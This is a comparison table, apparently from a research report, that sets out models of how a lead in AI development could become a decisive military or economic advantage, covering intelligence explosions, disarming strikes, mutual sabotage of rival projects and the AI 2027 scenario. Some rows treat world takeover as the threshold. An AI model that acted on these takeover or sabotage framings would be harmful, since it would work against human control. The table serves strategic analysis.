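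| Model | What it takes as the lead | What makes the lead grow or shrink | What counts as decisive | Nuclear weapons? | A six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing inequality from the first section | Months the follower is behind | Automated research; theft, copying and sabotage | Enough time to build and use a military capability | Indirectly, through the time needed to defeat them | Enough for software that takes up to three months to convert, too short for most hardware |
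| Kokotajlo's 30-year comparison | Progress that fits into the lead | Faster research; published ideas | Ability to take over the world | No | Enough if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era |
| Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison | Years of military technology | An intelligence explosion | Overwhelming military superiority | Yes, but he expects AI to overcome them | Enough if the explosion is rapid |
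| Biddle's Gulf War simulations | Better equipment | Skill and mistakes on each side | No threshold; he counts losses | No | No answer |
| Eth and Davidson's software explosion | Better AI software | Returns to research; limits on chips | Not defined | No | A 64-fold gap if software doubles every month |
| Cunningham and colleagues' feedback model | None; it covers one developer | Strength of the feedback; bottlenecks | Not defined | No | No answer |
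| Binder's industrial explosion | Head start in automating the economy | Doubling time; construction delays | Not defined | No | About 1.4 times the output at most |
| Disarming-strike arithmetic | Success rate against each warhead | Better sensors; decoys and extra warheads | No more warheads survive than the attacker would accept | Yes | No answer |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' mutual sabotage | A project close to dominance | Sabotage by rivals | A monopoly on superintelligence | Yes | Rivals would try to end it early |
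| Davidson's growth equation | A larger economy or a head start | Size; copying and trade | More than 90% of world output | No | 3.5 times the output after tenfold growth, without copying or trade |
| Sytsma's simulation | Gaps in technology, use and hardware | Feedback between the gaps; copying | 100 times the follower's income | No | A 100-fold gap within 20 years in 45% to 53% of runs |
| Lanchester's laws | Effectiveness and numbers | Losses in battle | Destroying the enemy force | No | No answer |
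| Hughes's salvo equations | Missiles that get past the defence | More missiles; better interception | Destroying the enemy fleet | No | No answer |
| Abraham and colleagues' race game | Extra value of getting AGI first | Nothing; the value is fixed | Not defined | No | No answer, but believing it decisive encourages racing |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | Participants' own beliefs | Participants' judgements | Left to participants | Indirectly, as a worry about stability with China | No answer |
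| Jackson's argument about accidents | Earlier benefits from AI | Cost of AI accidents | Largest total benefit over time | No | A follower with fewer accidents could overtake |
| *AI 2027* | Months the follower is behind | Automated research; theft and pooled chips | Not defined | Yes, as a deterrent AI might undermine | Officials in the story fear it could be enough |
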